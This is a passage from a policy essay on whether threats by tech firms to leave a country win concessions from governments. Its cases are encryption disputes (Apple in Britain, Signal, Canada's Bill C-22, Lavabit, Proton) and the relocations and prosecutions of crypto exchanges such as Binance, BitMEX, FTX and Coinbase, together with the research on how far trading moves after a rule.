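### Apple and the United Kingdom

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the home secretary to issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build or maintain a way to give the state data. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal that it exists. In January 2025 the Home Office served one on Apple. The Washington Post revealed the notice on 7 February and reported that the Home Office had demanded access to encrypted material stored by Apple users anywhere in the world.

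The dispute concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Under the ordinary settings, Apple holds the keys to most users' backups and can hand over their contents when it receives a valid legal demand. With Advanced Data Protection on, only the user has the keys. On 21 February Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said that existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. Apple's messaging service, iMessage, kept its end-to-end encryption.

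Apple also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a British court that hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused the Home Office's request to keep even the existence of the case secret.

American politicians began to object before Apple withdrew the feature. On 13 February Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Andy Biggs urged Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, to press Britain to drop the order. Later that month Gabbard called such a demand a serious violation of Americans' privacy, and President Trump compared it to Chinese practice. On 18 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data.

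The retreat was narrower than it first appeared. In early September the Home Office issued a new order, this time limited to British users, as the Financial Times reported on 1 October. Later that month the tribunal dismissed Apple's case against the January order, which left the newer one in place. In May 2026 Geist still described the feature as withdrawn and Apple as litigating before the tribunal. That litigation presumably concerns the September order, since the first case had closed.

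By withdrawing the feature, Apple avoided offering British customers a product that it had secretly weakened. But unlike American diplomacy, the withdrawal did not persuade the Home Office to cancel the order, which stayed in force for about six more months. It also gave the British authorities part of what they wanted, because Apple now held the keys to new British users' backups, and police with the right legal authority could obtain those backups. The withdrawal left British users with less protection and mainly benefited Apple's customers elsewhere.

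American pressure better explains Britain's retreat in August. Britain gave way on access to Americans' data, which the United States had objected to, and then renewed its demand for the data of people whom Washington had less reason to defend. Diplomacy did not restore the feature in Britain. Apple's refusal may have helped indirectly by prolonging the dispute long enough for diplomacy to work, but a company without the support of a powerful home government could not count on the same result.

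Apple has also been less willing to leave when it had more to lose. In 2018 it moved Chinese users' iCloud data, along with the encryption keys, to China, where a state-owned company runs the storage. China is one of Apple's largest markets and the place where its suppliers assemble most of its phones. The feature it withdrew in Britain was free and optional, and most customers had never turned it on.

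### Signal's threats in Britain, Sweden and Australia

Signal has more reason than Apple to refuse. It is a non-profit that depends on donations, so it has little revenue to lose in any one country, and private messaging is almost all it offers.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said in February 2023 that the company would leave Britain if the Online Safety Bill forced it to weaken its encryption. The bill allowed Ofcom, the communications regulator, to require services to scan for child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. WhatsApp, which has far more British users, also said it would not comply. In September a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would require scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. The bill became law in October with the power still in it, but the government had given Signal an excuse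 to stay, and it did.

Whittaker made the same threat in Sweden in February 2025, over a proposal to require messaging services to store messages for the authorities. In *Bill C-22’s Groundhog Day*, Geist attributes the long delay that followed to Signal's warning. The bill had still not passed when he wrote in May 2026. But the Swedish armed forces, which had encouraged personnel to use Signal, also objected, and their opposition may have mattered more than the threat. It also shows why the threat had some force, since the state itself would have lost a tool it used.

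Signal threatened to leave Australia over a law that was already in force. The 2018 act lets officials order companies to build new means of access, although they may not require a "systemic weakness". Signal has stayed, although Parliament has not repealed the act. Orders under the act are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the government has used this power against Signal. If Signal's threat was sincere, its continued presence suggests that the government has not tried.

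Signal has therefore not yet had to carry out its threat to withdraw from any of the three countries. Canada may be the first to make it choose between complying and leaving.

### Canada's Bill C-22

The Canadian dispute is unusually good evidence because companies made their threats in public while Parliament was still amending the bill. The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, introduced Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, on 12 March 2026. *Liberals water down police search powers bill during contentious overnight vote blitz* (Nardi, 2026) counts it as the federal government's ninth attempt in over three decades to reform lawful access. The bill's first part, which the parties generally supported, makes it easier for police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) to find out which company serves a suspect and get subscriber details.

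Companies have threatened to leave over the second part, which Parliament of Canada's *C-22* (2026) describes as a framework for ensuring that electronic service providers can help authorised people use their legal powers to obtain information. Cabinet could require "core" providers, probably large telecommunications and satellite companies, to build means of access and to keep metadata, such as records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for up to a year. The minister could impose similar duties on other providers through secret orders, which would need approval from the intelligence commissioner, an independent watchdog, but not from a court. Police would still need legal authority, usually a warrant, to see the data. The definition of a provider is broad enough to include messaging apps and VPNs.

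#### The threats of May 2026

In May Signal told the Globe and Mail that it would rather withdraw from Canada than break its privacy promises. On 2 June its vice-president for strategy, Udbhav Tiwari, told the House of Commons public safety committee (2026) that if Signal had to choose between betraying its users and leaving a market, "we will leave".

VPN companies also made threats, which Global News collected. NordVPN, based abroad, said it would consider limiting or removing its presence in Canada. DuckDuckGo said it would withdraw its VPN. Windscribe, based in Toronto, said it would move its headquarters and pay its taxes elsewhere. Executives from Apple and Google warned the committee about the bill but would not say whether their companies would leave.

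Canada is a host state for Signal and NordVPN but the home state for Windscribe, so Windscribe's threat to leave would be much harder to carry out. Tom's Guide's *If we can't uphold our privacy policy while based in Canada* reports that its chief executive, Yegor Sak, had already promised in an earlier question-and-answer session to leave if Canada made VPN companies log their users' activity. Tailscale, another Toronto company, described a partial exit, in which it might have to serve European customers without Canadian staff or hosting. A government could easily miss such a departure, because the head office would stay in place while new business went abroad.

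These companies could move to the United States, which restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but has no federal law requiring general data retention. Its main wiretapping statute, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, requires telecommunications carriers to maintain a means of interception but excludes messaging services. In *Tech Exodus*, Geist uses this contrast to argue that the companies were not bluffing. A Canadian VPN company could move a short distance across the border and lawfully continue to keep no logs.

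#### The government's reply

The government replied that the companies had misread the bill. *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community, summarises briefing notes from May by Public Safety Canada, the minister's department. According to the notes, the bill is "encryption-neutral" and does not require backdoors, which are deliberate weaknesses that give outsiders access. Providers may also decline any requirement that would introduce a "systemic vulnerability". According to the official key messages for CSIS in the Government of Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security* (2026), the bill would not change the type of information the service can collect without a warrant.

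How far this reply answers the companies depends on what counts as a systemic vulnerability. In an example Tiwari gave the committee, the government could order Signal to add a police officer to a group chat as a hidden participant. Messages would still be encrypted, but the officer's device could decrypt them. The government could truthfully say that it had not broken the encryption, even though Signal's product no longer kept conversations private.

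#### What Parliament changed

In late May Anandasangaree said he would not shorten the one-year retention period, because police needed it. About three weeks later, the government's own amendments cut it to six months. The House of Commons public safety committee's *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026) gives the wording of the June amendments. The table compares them with the original bill and the version that left the Senate in December.

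| Issue | Bill as introduced | After the House, June | After the Senate, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata retention | Up to one year | Up to six months, for categories that cabinet considers essential | Still up to six months, including data that providers do not now collect |
| Systemic vulnerability | Companies had to show a higher level of risk | A credible risk based on international technical standards, except one confined to people under a warrant or similar authority | No reference to technical standards; covers altered data; keeps the exception |
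| Decryption | No specific protection | No duty to decrypt unless the provider supplied the encryption and has the key | Unchanged |
| Secret orders | No two-year limit | Valid for up to two years; the minister may allow disclosure | Must also be necessary and proportionate |

Nardi reports that the June definition of a systemic vulnerability lowered the bar for proving one, which should make it easier for companies to refuse an order. But the definition's new exception may cover Tiwari's hidden participant if police use it only against a suspect named in a warrant. Signal would answer that the tool endangers every user as soon as it exists. It is unclear from the definition's text which reading is right.

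Tiwari had told the committee that Signal wanted Parliament to withdraw the second part. Failing that, he asked for a ban on weakening or bypassing encryption, a rule that providers cannot be made to collect metadata they do not already hold, court approval of orders, and independent technical review. The House granted none of these in full. The decryption clause protects Signal from having to produce keys it does not have, but it does not clearly rule out other changes to the app. BetaKit's *Bill C-22 passes third reading after Liberals adopt measures to limit debate* quotes Geist's view that companies considering an exit were unlikely to think the amendments fully addressed their concerns.

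The House passed the bill on 18 June. The government had already cut short the committee's work, and according to Geist (2026), it then approved several bills through a single motion, without further debate or individual votes. The minister's office blamed the opposition for obstructing the committee.

#### Windscribe after the House vote

Windscribe's public tone softened over the summer. TechRadar's *'No changes to our logging or privacy policies'* reports that the company's support account told a worried Reddit user that the new law was an internal matter that customers should not notice. The account still maintained the substance of the threat, arguing that a VPN company operating outside Canada does not have to comply with Canadian law.

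Moving its headquarters out of Canada would protect Windscribe more in practice than in law. The bill covers services provided to people in Canada as well as companies that do business there, so the company would still fall under it if it kept its Canadian customers. But Canada would find it much harder to inspect or fine a company with no staff or property in the country.

Windscribe also publishes a warrant canary, a regularly updated statement that it has never received certain kinds of secret demand. If the updates stop, readers are meant to assume that something has changed. A canary can let a firm warn its customers without openly breaching a secrecy order. Without one, the bill's secrecy rules might prevent a company that wants to leave from telling its users why.

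#### The Senate and the encryption safeguard

The Senate's national security committee finished its work on 25 November. Geist (2026) reports in *Doubling Down on Metadata* that the committee adopted 11 of 19 proposed amendments, eight of them with the government's support. The most important of the other three requires cabinet and the minister to be satisfied that each obligation they impose is necessary and proportionate. The committee rejected a proposal to limit retention to metadata that providers already collect, and a motion to reopen the question failed on a 6–6 tie. Public Safety officials had told senators that such a limit would undermine one of the bill's main aims. The rejection most directly affects no-log VPN companies, because they sell a service that doesn't keep such records.

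On 3 December Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment to prevent the government from using the second part of the bill to compel providers to decrypt information or weaken any electronic protection, including end-to-end encryption. The Senate defeated it by 49 votes to 13, with seven abstentions. *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) reports that Senator Tony Dean opposed the amendment, arguing that it would erode police powers and that it was unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. When a colleague objected that it could not be both, Dean answered that he believed it could. Both objections can hold, since a clause can be redundant for encryption and still block other techniques that police want, which are the techniques Signal fears.

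The Senate then passed the bill by 58 votes to 6, with three abstentions, and sent it back to the House of Commons. As of 5 December 2026 it is not yet law. The House must still decide on the Senate's amendments, and the government opposed the requirement that obligations be necessary and proportionate. Signal and NordVPN have not left Canada, and Windscribe has not moved its headquarters. Even after the bill becomes law, a company might wait until a regulation or an order applies to it.

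The threats probably contributed to the changes in June, but nobody can say by how much, because the bar association, civil liberties groups, opposition parties and the chairs of two US House committees were also criticising the bill. The government had the votes to pass the bill and was willing to shorten the retention period, but it kept the powers that had led companies to threaten to leave.

### The Online News Act

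Canada had already faced similar threats from two much larger companies, Meta and Google. The Online News Act of 2023 required them to bargain with publishers over payment for news on their platforms, and an arbitrator could set the terms if talks failed. Both companies said they would remove news from their Canadian services to avoid the obligation. Geist recalls in *Bill C-22’s Groundhog Day* that witnesses told Senate committees the companies were bluffing and would negotiate once the law required it.

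The witnesses were wrong about Meta, which began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 and was still doing so in May 2026. The federal government stopped advertising on the two platforms, but Meta kept the block. Canadians lost a way of finding news, and publishers lost traffic and the payments they had hoped for.

Google stayed, agreeing in November 2023 to pay news organisations C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, through a single collective. The government had earlier estimated that the law would cost Google about C$172 million a year. Google had mainly objected to a liability without a known limit, and the agreement fixed the amount it would pay.

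Meta and Google faced the same law but had different alternatives. Meta said that news made up less than 3 per cent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, so it could remove news and keep nearly all of its business. Blocking news was less attractive to Google because people use a search engine to find current information, and a block would have damaged its main product. The government also had more to lose if Google blocked news, especially after Meta had done so, because publishers would have lost another major source of readers. Both sides therefore had a reason to settle, and in Nash's model the payment divided what they gained by avoiding a block.

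The case gives officials reason to be careful, because a threat to leave can be real even when experienced observers call it a bluff, and a company that makes one may still accept a better offer. Such a compromise is less likely with encryption companies, because partial access to a secret key is harder to arrange than a 40 per cent cut in a payment.

### Closing down and moving away

Lavabit exited in the most drastic way, by shutting down. It was a small American email service that encrypted its customers' stored mail, and its users included Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013. While investigating one account, the FBI obtained an order for the private keys that protected all of the service's web traffic. Those keys could have exposed some 400,000 other customers. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied them printed in type too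 small to use easily. A judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy. He complied after two days, then closed the service on 8 August 2013.

Levison could not withdraw from the United States and continue elsewhere, because he, his company and his servers were all there. Closing the service protected future messages, but it ended his business and did not free him from the order he had already received. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling the next year. The closure came too late to help him bargain for better terms, but it may have helped other firms by showing officials that demanding a master key could destroy the service they hoped to monitor.

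In 2025 the Swiss government proposed extending its surveillance rules to services such as encrypted email and VPNs. Proton, a Swiss company that offers both, said it would leave if the changes took effect. According to Geist's *Tech Exodus*, Proton began moving infrastructure to Germany, and the government then paused the proposal to study its effects. Proton is unusual in that it started to move before the rules were final. Swiss privacy had been part of its brand, so it had something to lose by moving, which made its threat easier to believe.

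The pause came after Proton's move, but the move may not have caused it, because other companies and Swiss politicians had also attacked the proposal. The move did give the government evidence that it could lose investment.

### What made the threats credible

Bargaining theory suggests several conditions that make a threat to leave credible, and the one with the clearest support is that the firm would lose little by leaving. Companies that carried out an exit while staying in business mostly gave up little: Apple gave up an optional feature, Meta gave up links that made up a small part of its feeds, and VPN companies moved some servers out of India. When firms would have lost a lot by leaving, they looked for alternatives. Google negotiated, and Windscribe was still in Canada six months after its threat.

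A firm's reputation with other governments matters most when it sells secrecy. This makes Signal's threat to withdraw believable, even though it has never withdrawn over such a law. Apple has less at stake because it sells many other things, and its arrangements in China make an absolute promise harder to believe.

The evidence that a prepared destination helps companies is weaker. Switzerland paused its plans after Proton put servers in Germany, but India did not relent when VPN companies used servers in Singapore. Windscribe could feasibly move to the United States, but the Canadian government has so far been willing to risk its departure. Past exits have not swayed Canadian ministers much either. After seeing Meta remove news and Apple withdraw its feature from Britain, they still told companies that their fears about Bill C-22 were mistaken.

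A credible threat to leave was also not enough to win concessions, because officials could believe that a VPN company would leave and still consider the loss acceptable. The clearest concessions came when the state faced a larger loss, as Canada did with Google and Britain did when the United States took up Apple's complaint.

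## Moving the legal home: crypto exchanges

Crypto exchanges match buyers and sellers of Bitcoin and other digital currencies, and usually hold customers' coins for them. They have responded to laws they dislike by moving their headquarters, sometimes more than once in a year, whereas encryption companies have mostly withdrawn a product and stayed where they were. Few businesses of comparable size have so few fixed assets, so exchanges are a good test of whether being able to relocate gives a firm power over governments.

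### What an exchange can take with it

An exchange runs on software that pairs orders and keeps accounts. Dufouleur (2026) explains in *Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect* that trades between customers appear only in the exchange's own ledger. The exchange also holds the cryptographic keys to the coins. It can rent servers in many countries and copy everything to them in days. Programmers can work wherever they can get a visa, and setting up a new holding company requires some forms and a fee. An exchange can therefore move its legal home within weeks.

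When an exchange moves its legal home, its customers stay where they are. To turn wages into crypto and crypto back into money they can spend, they usually need a bank that will deal with the exchange. Dufouleur notes that customers can usually trade only in their local currency, partly because they must hold a bank account in the country where they registered. *Regulating cryptocurrencies*, a VoxEU column by the economists Raphael Auer and Stijn Claessens, uses this need for a bank account to explain why national rules have any force in a global market, since trading offshore may require a foreign one. Licences are also local, because a state issues them for business with its own residents or from its own territory.

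Suppose an exchange earns 100 a year, 40 of it from customers in its home country, and a new rule on serving those customers would cost it 15. If it moves abroad and keeps them, the rule still applies and it saves nothing. If it moves and drops them, it saves 15 but loses 40. Leaving pays only if home customers bring in less than 15. Moving does, however, let an exchange escape a rule that applies to companies based in the country, whoever their customers are.

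### Binance leaves China and Japan

Changpeng Zhao, a Chinese-born Canadian programmer, founded Binance in 2017. South China Morning Post's *How China’s crackdown helped Binance become the world’s largest cryptocurrency exchange* places the founding in Hong Kong, while Courthouse News places it in Shanghai. At first Binance only let customers swap one cryptocurrency for another, so it didn't need a bank to take in their money.

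In September 2017 the Chinese authorities ordered domestic exchanges to shut, and Zhao quickly moved Binance's headquarters and servers to Tokyo. He could not have gained leverage by threatening to leave, because the officials wanted him to go. China's hold over Binance came from the people and premises the company still had there. The Block's *Binance obscured links to China for years* reports that the Financial Times found, from internal documents, that Binance used an office in China until the end of 2019 and paid some employees through a Chinese bank. Binance said the newspaper had mischaracterised events. If the documents are accurate, Binance still had staff in China about two years after it moved its servers.

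Many other exchanges also moved their servers abroad in 2017 and carried on as before, according to Jiemian's *Running for cover*. They could do this because the 2017 order depended on where an exchange was located. In September 2021 ten Chinese agencies sought to end this by making it illegal for overseas firms to provide crypto services to investors in China. Huobi, one of the largest exchanges, then shut its mainland customers' accounts.

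Japan began requiring exchanges to register in 2017. In March 2018 its Financial Services Agency warned Binance that it was serving Japanese residents online without registration and had let them open accounts without checking their identities. The agency threatened criminal charges if this continued, according to a report carried by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Japan's power came from its resident customers, and Binance's Tokyo office made the threat of prosecution more immediate. Binance reportedly left its Japanese offices for Malta at about this time, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Trading Platform Binance Phasing Out Services to Residents of Japan*. It later began phasing out its Japanese customers as well. In 2023 Binance accepted the registration requirement it had left to avoid, returning to Japan after buying a small exchange that was already registered there.

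### Malta, and years without a headquarters

Malta had just written rules for the crypto industry, and its prime minister publicly welcomed Binance. But in February 2020, after a news report called the company "Malta-based", the Malta Financial Services Authority's *Public Statement* (2020) said that the regulator had never authorised Binance to operate in the crypto sphere and was checking whether the company did anything in Malta at all. Binance replied that there were regulated Binance entities around the world, some of them run by partners (The Block, *Binance is ‘not authorised’ to operate in Malta*). Malta had little leverage over Binance beyond the power to contradict it, which deprived the company of a respectable address.

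Zhao told the South China Morning Post in 2018 that the headquarters was wherever the leadership team went. For years afterwards Binance named no permanent headquarters, which made it awkward to sue but also meant that no regulator could vouch for the whole group. In June 2021 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced that Binance's British subsidiary was not permitted to carry on regulated business. Within weeks Barclays and Santander stopped their British customers from sending money to the exchange. The website still worked in Britain, but users found it harder to get pounds into their accounts. Later that July Zhao said that Binance wanted licences everywhere and would set up regional headquarters. The banks' restrictions influenced this change more than Malta's denial had.

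### The American case against Binance

Binance officially stopped serving Americans in 2019, when it opened a separate American exchange, Binance.US. According to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023), which reproduces the prosecutors' statement, Binance worked to keep the Americans who traded most. Executives planned to help these "VIP" customers open new accounts in the names of offshore companies, and staff called them to encourage them to give answers suggesting that they lived outside the United States. More of Binance's customers had come from the United States than from any other country, and American users brought it more than $1.6 billion in profit between August 2017 and October 2022.

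American agencies based their case on those customers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which polices derivatives, sued in March 2023, and its chairman said that "no location, or claimed lack of location" would prevent the agency from protecting American investors. The announcement, CFTC (2023), thanks the regulators of the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands, Singapore and the United Kingdom for their assistance. Evidently, a company with an offshore address could not rely on the offshore regulator to withhold its information from American agencies.

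On 21 November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking laws on money laundering, money transmission and sanctions. It agreed to forfeit $2.5 billion, pay a $1.8 billion fine and accept an outside monitor for three years. The total was more than two and a half times its profit from American users. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, required its own five-year monitor and the company's "complete exit from the United States". Here the state imposed departure, which firms use as a threat. InvestmentNews' *Binance to pay $4.3B in settlement as firm, CEO plead guilty* (2023) notes that the exchange could continue operating, which meant in other countries.

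Zhao was living in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, yet he flew to Seattle to plead guilty in person. Because he was not in American custody, the better explanation for the settlement is what would have happened to Binance had he stayed away. He could have stayed out of prison, but Binance would have become a much smaller company. It had caused at least $898 million of trades between American users and users in Iran, which exposed it to sanctions, and few banks that need dollars would knowingly handle money for a company under American sanctions. Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, said that an institution, "wherever located", must follow American rules if it wants the benefits of the American financial system.

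### The pardon, Abu Dhabi and the European licence

Prosecutors asked for three years in prison for Zhao. In April 2024 a judge gave him four months, which he served. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, and the White House described the prosecution as part of the previous administration's war on cryptocurrency. Critics pointed to a deal earlier that year in which MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi, bought a $2 billion stake in Binance with a digital token issued by the Trump family's crypto company. Zhao denied any connection. The pardon removed his conviction but left the company's plea and penalty in place. Whatever the reasons for the pardon, Zhao obtained it through politics in Washington after the company's moves abroad had failed to protect him.

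Binance's main platform had no regulator until December 2025, when Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone with its own courts and rulebook, licensed three Binance companies. By November 2026 its licensed structure there covered securities trading, clearing, custody and issuance, according to Al Bayan's *«بينانس» تبني إطاراً تنظيمياً في «سوق أبوظبي»* (2026). Binance thereby gave Abu Dhabi a power over it that it had not willingly given any state before. It also gained a court to turn to, whereas an exchange that denies having a home would have more trouble choosing where to seek an order. After thieves took $6.3 billion in crypto on 29 October 2026, an Abu Dhabi court granted Binance a freezing order (Nagraj, 2026, *Binance Abu Dhabi mega-injunction ‘one of largest freezing orders ever made’*).

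The new legal home did not settle Binance's position in Europe. The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires an exchange to get a licence from one member state, which is then valid in all of them. Binance applied in Greece. In June 2026, two weeks before the 1 July deadline, Texas Guardian's *Binance set to lose approval to serve EU customers* reported that the application was heading for rejection. Binance responded that it had no plans to leave Europe, according to PYMNTS's *Binance Pledges to Remain in EU Following License Troubles* (2026). In August it was reportedly still opening accounts for EU residents, according to Faridi's *Binance Is Reportedly Onboarding European Users* (2026). Euronews' *EU watchdogs question Binance over unlicensed European operations* (2026) reports that by 1 October regulators were asking why it was still doing so.

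The argument that control of customers gives a state control of the exchange is weakest on enforcement. A licensing rule has no effect on a foreign website until somebody enforces it, and Binance made money from Americans for about six years before it paid a penalty. Europe can enforce its rules through banks, fines and prosecution, as Britain and the United States did.

### BitMEX and FTX

BitMEX, an exchange for bitcoin derivatives, registered in the Seychelles and for years took deposits only in bitcoin, so American officials had no customer bank accounts to block. It is therefore a clearer test than Binance of whether having American customers is enough to give the United States leverage over an exchange. In October 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the company, and prosecutors in New York charged its three founders. The prosecutors alleged that one founder, Arthur Hayes,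 had boasted that bribing the Seychelles authorities cost only a coconut.

The exchange had claimed to exclude Americans, but many got in with a VPN. It also had staff in the United States, where the FBI arrested one founder, Samuel Reed. Hayes and the third founder, Benjamin Delo, later flew there to surrender. The company paid $100 million to settle with regulators in 2021. The founders pleaded guilty the next year and received probation, which for Hayes began with home detention. President Trump pardoned all three in March 2025. Prosecutors had power over the exchange and its founders because it had American customers, two of the founders were American citizens, and all three presumably wanted to be able to travel.

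FTX moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, under a new Bahamian law for crypto businesses. It collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Bahamian police arrested its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, that December at the request of the United States, and he was in New York within ten days. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. FTX had taken money from American investors and lenders and passed customers' deposits through American bank accounts. The case is weaker evidence about licensing rules than BitMEX, because taking customers' money is a crime nearly everywhere and the Bahamas had its own reasons to cooperate. But it shows a risk of choosing a small home state, which may be neither able nor willing to protect a firm from a large state.

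### New York's BitLicense: an exodus that happened

American exchanges have often warned that strict rules would drive them abroad. Schwartz (2023), in *As the crypto industry warns of offshoring, Binance represents the worst-case scenario*, calls this tired rhetoric that bankers had used for years. In 2015 one group of firms did leave, but only New York State. The state's Department of Financial Services had issued a rule, soon known as the BitLicense, that required most crypto businesses serving New Yorkers to hold a licence, check customers' identities and keep detailed records. Applying cost $5,000 in fees and far more in lawyers' time. Bitstamp, a European exchange, said it spent about $100,000 in total.

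At least ten companies stopped serving the state that August rather than apply for a BitLicense. They included the exchanges Kraken, Bitfinex and Poloniex, and ShapeShift, a service for swapping coins. None of these four had obtained a licence ten years later, and Kraken was still turning New Yorkers away. Other companies took the business. Circle received the first licence in September 2015, Coinbase followed in January 2017, and PayPal entered in 2020.

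The department kept the rule, but in 2020 it created a conditional licence, which lets a newcomer operate in partnership with a licensed firm, and made it easier to add new coins. These changes answered complaints about cost and delay, but they came five years after the companies left and kept the main duties in place. The state could wait because New Yorkers always had somewhere else to trade. The companies that left had few customers in the state in 2015 and avoided a cost that was large for a start-up, so both sides could accept the result.

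New York could still pursue a firm that left the state if the firm kept its customers there. The state's attorney general investigated Bitfinex, which had kept dealing with New Yorkers, and an appeals court rejected the company's argument that the state had no jurisdiction. Bitfinex and its affiliate Tether paid $18.5 million in 2021 and agreed to stop all trading with New Yorkers.

The departures may still have limited what the rule could achieve. *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021), a study of fake trades on exchanges, calculates that the five exchanges regulated under the BitLicense handled 0.8 per cent of the volume reported worldwide. Their real share was higher, because the study also finds large-scale fake trading at unregulated exchanges, but New York was still closely supervising only a small part of the market.

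### Coinbase threatens to leave, and stays

Coinbase, the largest American exchange, had a harder choice than the firms that left New York, because it earned most of its revenue from Americans and its shares trade on Nasdaq. In March 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned Coinbase that it was likely to sue. The agency considered the exchange an unregistered securities market because it regarded many of the tokens traded there as securities, like company shares. In April the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in London that relocating was an option if American rules did not become clearer. The company obtained a licence in Bermuda that month and opened an exchange there in May for customers outside the United States.

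Three weeks after the London remark, Armstrong said in Dubai that Coinbase would not relocate. The SEC had little reason to believe the threat to relocate, and it sued Coinbase on 6 June. Even if based in Bermuda, Coinbase would have needed the same SEC registration to keep its American customers, who provided most of its business. The Bermuda exchange let Coinbase sell derivatives to foreigners without giving up anything at home.

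Coinbase relied on voice instead, in court and in elections. Its results in court were mixed. In March 2024 a federal judge let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase proceed, but in January 2025 she allowed the company to take the central legal question to an appeals court before trial. That month a different appeals court ruled that the SEC had not properly explained its refusal to write rules for the industry. Coinbase was also one of the main donors to Fairshake, a group of political committees that spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. About $40 million of that went towards defeating Sherrod Brown, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and a critic of the industry.

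On 27 February 2025, five weeks after the new administration took office, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase before any court had decided the central question. It also dropped its cases against Kraken and, in May, Binance. The best evidence about the cause is that Binance got the same result as Coinbase, even though it had pleaded guilty to crimes, had agreed to leave the country and had no American headquarters to threaten to move. The change of administration explains the timing and breadth of the dismissals far better than Armstrong's statements about relocating.

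Voice deserves some of the credit, though it is hard to say how much. Donald Trump promised a crypto conference in July 2024 that he would dismiss the SEC's chairman, presumably to win votes and donations. But Fairshake did not spend on the presidential race, and Trump would probably have won without the industry. The industry's money had a more direct effect in Congress. In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a steady value such as one dollar. The House also passed a broader bill, the CLARITY Act, to divide supervision of crypto markets between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In January 2026 Armstrong announced that Coinbase could not support the Senate's draft of that bill, and the Banking Committee postponed its vote the same day, a faster response than Coinbase had ever got by talking about Bermuda.

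The threat of exit did help politicians who wanted looser rules. They could argue that America was driving the industry abroad, and firms that opened foreign offices made this sound plausible. Coinbase has kept opening such offices. In August 2026 it won approval in Abu Dhabi to arrange deals in tokenised securities and hold them for clients, according to CairoScene's *Coinbase Establishes International Tokenisation Hub in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Its only change of legal home was within the United States. In November 2025 it announced that it would move its incorporation from Delaware to Texas, which affected where shareholders' complaints are heard but made no difference to federal regulators.

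### How far trading moves after a rule

The largest measured movement followed China's shutdown. *The Looming Threat of China* (2018) reports that trades in Chinese yuan made up 98 per cent of all Bitcoin exchange activity in December 2016, and that Chinese exchanges had less than 1 per cent of the market after officials closed the remaining loopholes in early 2018. But much of the fall came before the shutdown. Chinese exchanges had charged no trading fees, so inflating volume was cheap, and activity collapsed when they introduced fees in early 2017.

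Ordinary regulation seems to cause much less movement. In *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, Feinstein and Werbach (2021) tested the common warning that regulation drives trading abroad. They collected dozens of major regulatory actions in China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and looked for unusual changes in Bitcoin and Ethereum trading around each one. Across hundreds of versions of the test, they found essentially no evidence that traders left or arrived. Their summary, *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), concludes that capital flight should not be a first-order concern for policymakers. This conclusion is a little stronger than the data allow, because most of the uncertainty ranges for 23 American actions extended far on both sides of zero, so the tests could have missed a moderate outflow.

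*Global Bitcoin Markets and Local Regulations* used a similar method but reached a different result. It covered six markets that accounted for 99 per cent of world Bitcoin trading in February 2018, and found that local rules depressed local trading for some time, although less in countries with open financial systems. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Dufouleur dated rules in 28 countries from when they took effect, not from when officials announced them. She found significant effects on Bitcoin prices in the long term but none in the short term. She also found that partial bans, most of them aimed at banks, pushed local prices further from the dollar price, as one would expect if banks are the link between a national market and the rest of the world.

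The most precise evidence comes from how exchanges responded when Europe's MiCA rules made it hard to keep offering USDT, the largest stablecoin. Its issuer, Tether, had not sought authorisation, while the issuer of the rival USDC had obtained it. In *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?*, Borri and Shakhnov (2026) compared four exchanges that drew more than 10 per cent of their web visitors from the EU with ten that drew fewer, over the 15 days before and after 1 April 2025. All four had removed USDT for European users. On those four, USDC's share of trading in the two coins started at roughly 46 per cent and rose by about 6 percentage points relative to the other ten. The whole change came from USDT, whose volume fell by about 20 per cent relative to the other exchanges. Across all 14 exchanges, USDC's share rose only from 17.7 to 18.2 per cent.

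The sample is small, and the four exchanges also have many American users, so an event in the United States that April could have affected the figures. Binance also removed USDT for Europeans but is counted among the ten because most of its traffic comes from elsewhere, which probably makes the measured effect too small. The result still fits the rest of the evidence. Exchanges kept their European customers but changed what they sold them. Europe decided what its residents could easily buy but had almost no influence on what people elsewhere traded.

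Companies that are still choosing where to start move more readily. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) studied initial coin offerings from 2014 to 2021, in which start-ups raised money by selling new tokens. It found that after the SEC announced in July 2017 that American securities law covered many of these sales, Europe gained about 14 more offerings a month per region than other parts of the world, allowing for the global boom and bust. But China and South Korea banned coin offerings that September, so some of the projects that went to Europe may have been avoiding those bans.

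### Where relocation does give leverage

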